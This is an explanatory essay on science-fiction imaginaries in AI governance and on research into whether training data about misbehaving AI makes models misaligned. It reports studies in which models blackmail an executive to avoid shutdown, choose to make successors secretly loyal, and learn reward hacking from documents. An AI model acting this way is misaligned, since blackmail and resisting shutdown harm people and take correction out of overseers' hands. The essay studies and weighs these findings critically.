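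*The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) traces part of the debate over who should control AI to speculative fiction. Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to the film *Her* when introducing a new version of ChatGPT. AI researchers also joke nervously about building Skynet. These examples show people borrowing images from films, but they don't show whether a film changed any decision.

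Finn's better point is that the industry's advocates contradict themselves when they say that AI is extremely dangerous, that they must build it quickly, and that only the industry can govern it. He thinks people accept this because AI's progress seems inevitable, when it depends on human choices.

### Three futures and the choices they leave out

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examine how such visions might limit what governments consider. They use Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a group's shared picture of the future that institutions help to keep in place. They compare three texts by asking what future each describes, who benefits, what part technology plays, and how much control people still have.

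The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, describes a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, and wants an international effort to halt or strictly control its development. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance through growth and treats regulation as an enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and would refuse harmful systems even if engineers could build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three visions make the future look predetermined and push policy towards extremes, when governments need practical rules they can adjust.

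Their own summaries only partly support this charge. A group that calls for a halt must think a halt is possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute explicitly treats AI as something people can reject. The charge fits Andreessen best. He also associates his critics' worries with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. This is Yudkowsky's fallacy in reverse, because a danger can be real even if it has appeared in fiction.

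One text per group can show what its writers recommend, but not what any government did as a result. In earlier research that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. This does not prove that a story caused the policies, because officials may describe AI as inevitable to justify money they already want to spend.

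The claim about narrowed choices is easier to believe given measures that belong to none of the three futures. One example is Alex Ellery's limit on how many times a machine can copy itself. It would make sense to someone who fears extinction and to someone who only wants to protect a mine, but nobody would campaign for it as a vision of the future.

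## What the stories do to the models trained on them

Developers also train AI models on these stories. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, adjusting itself slightly after each mistake. Someone who then tells the model that it is an AI assistant is in effect asking it to predict what an AI would do. The writing it can draw on includes stories about HAL 9000 and Skynet, and decades of essays about machines like them.

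Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for the worry that training AI on text about AI behaving badly makes it behave badly. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of how this might work. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Alexander Turner, who studies the effect at Google DeepMind, thinks the mechanism is probably real but calls the danger "pretty hypothetical".

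*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related idea called the persona selection model. On this account, a model learns many characters in its first round of training, and later training selects one and refines it into the assistant. The fictional villains would still be in the model, and the practical question would be what brings them out.

### The same model with different text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text. For another, they removed about 9 per cent of the documents to filter out most discussion of AI, including passages about villains like HAL 9000. Others had ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the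 total, in which AIs facing a high-stakes choice behaved either badly or well.

Each model then answered 4,174 two-option questions. In one, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI is asked to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

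| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 31 per cent is the best evidence here that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed news, technical papers and novels together, so the result cannot show which of them caused the harm.

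The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is much weaker evidence. It did not carry over to the held-out questions, and random guessing would score 50 per cent, so neither figure shows a clear preference for misbehaving. But bad examples had a large effect when they came at the very end of this training, and that effect did carry over.

Tice and colleagues next gave every model the same assistant training and told it to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the questions that the documents covered, the model trained on ordinary text now chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on good examples 9 per cent. The model trained on bad examples throughout chose badly 21 per cent of the time, less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The model given bad examples only late in training still did so 43 per cent of the time, so the timing seems to matter a great deal. Perhaps early exposure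 to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to remove. The 21 per cent result counts against the view that more stories about bad AI must produce worse AI.

### Huckleberry Finn's AI companion

Only some of the added documents were science fiction passages and film plots. The rest were written as research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters, and all of them dealt with the kinds of situation in the questions.

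In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues tested fiction by itself. One set of stories added kind AIs to old novels, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, and the other followed a virtuous character with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents. Much of a long story is about scenery and other characters, and a small model may not be able to generalize from a story like Huckleberry Finn's to a question about designing its own successor.

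This is slight evidence against the idea that fiction has a special power over models. But it concerns only good AIs, and Tice and colleagues do not report the opposite experiment, in which only novels about bad AIs are added.

### Blackmail as the next scene

The best-known case is a test that Anthropic published in 2025, in which an AI with access to a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs, and models from other companies did much the same. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers had deliberately closed off every ethical way for the models to reach their goals, and that the company knew of no such case in real use.

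A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded it, but thought a gap in the safety training was the more likely cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools or email account to use. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it the way such stories usually go.

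Researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly tied good behaviour to the Claude character. The rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude, however, and the experiment does not show where the other characters got their habits.

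Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on new documents. Some were about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories seem to have had their own effect, since adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. None of the stories was written to address blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

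So stories can improve a model's behaviour in situations that the stories never mention. That makes it more believable that other stories could have made behaviour worse, but it does not show that they did. In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations that contained no fictional AIs, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Misconduct across three tests fell from 22 per cent to almost zero, but that is no reason to conclude that Claude had learned blackmail from bad advice.

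### From a hypothesis to a headline

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", but they did not measure this effect or compare a model trained on science fiction with one trained without it. The shorter public version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, traces the behaviour to the model's first round of training but doesn't identify the texts responsible. On X, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could just as easily mean news stories or safety research.

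The press was less careful. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that the company thought it had found the reason in fictional stories, then quoted the post about internet text. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) said Anthropic traced the behaviour to "the corpus of science fiction", but added later that the explanation may not be complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) had an equally confident headline, but quoted the words "most likely".

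Futurism's *Blame Game* complains that Anthropic blamed everybody on the internet for its own model's conduct. This is a bit unfair, because the post it quotes goes on to say that the company's later training "wasn't making it worse — but it also wasn't making it better". This part of the explanation also has the most evidence behind it, since better safety training largely removed the behaviour.

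The clearest reported case of a model picking up a bad character from text about AI involves research transcripts, not fiction. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included transcripts the company had published from its own experiments on deception.

### What later training leaves behind

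OpenAI trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on Tice and colleagues' documents, and then trained it to reason through maths and coding problems. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that the documents still affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions like those in the original study. The effect mostly disappeared on more realistic tests, including some that gave the model tools.

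Blackmail was a partial exception. The model trained on good examples resisted it better than the one trained on bad examples, as the theory predicts, but both resisted it better than a model trained on neither. If descriptions of misbehaving AIs teach a model to blackmail, the model trained on bad examples should have done worst. OpenAI suggests that any text about the subject may make the ethical issue more noticeable to the model. Its experiment left out safety training and used only one kind of document, so it does not settle whether such descriptions teach blackmail, but the result fits poorly with headlines saying that they do.

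Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small number of training examples can undo what a model has learned from documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about clerks who follow a fair charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. The model then practised on 8,192 assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice assignments with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

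This is bad news for developers who hope that good stories will keep a model honest, because a few careless examples might cancel the stories' effect. It is also some comfort to novelists. If later training so easily overrides the effect of 190 million tokens on a single theme, it can probably override that of a scattering of old science fiction too, provided that it covers the same kind of situation. Claude 4's later training did not. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect needs very prominent text and almost no corrective training afterwards, and that any single story is "a drop in the ocean". The group wrote *AI 2027*, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI's results mostly support it.

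### Machines with nothing to hide

Tice and colleagues' questions cover deceiving people, seeking power and avoiding shutdown, and Anthropic's tests cover blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. These would be the right tests for a model that had learned from stories about robot revolts, but Bradbury's house does none of these things. A model that had learned to behave like the house might pass every test and still continue a task that no longer served anyone, such as sending a weekly report to an office that had closed.

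Neither study isolates stories of this kind, so nobody knows whether they have any such effect. Finding out would take a different test. Researchers could train models with and without stories like "Twilight" and "Autofac", give each model a routine task and evidence that the person it serves has gone, and count how often it stops to check whether anyone still wants the work.

Of these machines, the paperclip maximiser is the closest to what the studies tested. Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned options in their questions to be useful for almost any goal, as instrumental goals are in Bostrom's argument. The reasoning Claude wrote out before blackmailing Kyle was also instrumental, and it expressed no hatred of him. The scenario had given Claude the goal of serving American interests, and Claude noted that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so".

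Claude may have learned this reasoning from Bostrom or from people who repeat him. But a science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article objected that machines misbehave in stories for the same reason they would in reality, which is that resisting shutdown helps a machine achieve its goal. Anthropic's researchers had supplied the goal, the threat and the affair, and left Claude no honest way out. The transcript would probably look much the same whether Claude had learned the reasoning from these writers or worked it out from the situation.

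One piece of evidence bears directly on machines that pursue a proxy. Transformer reports that Anthropic found, in preliminary research, that training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend) made the model do it more. Wiener's bottle factory does something similar by producing bottles that nobody buys. AI Futures Project answers that reward hacking fell steeply after any later training that dealt with behaviour. The documents also described reward hacking directly, whereas "Watchbird" leaves the reader to work out what went wrong with the definition of murder.

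Sheckley meant "Watchbird" as a warning, but a model trained on it might not learn the warning. Baines and colleagues mention research by Harry Mayne and others showing that models can learn a claim, though imperfectly, from documents that deny it, so a story about what machines should never do may partly teach them to do it. The good examples that worked well for Tice and colleagues often show an AI considering the bad option and explaining why it chooses the other one. Most machines in these older stories never consider a second option, so the stories give a model little reasoning to copy, good or bad.
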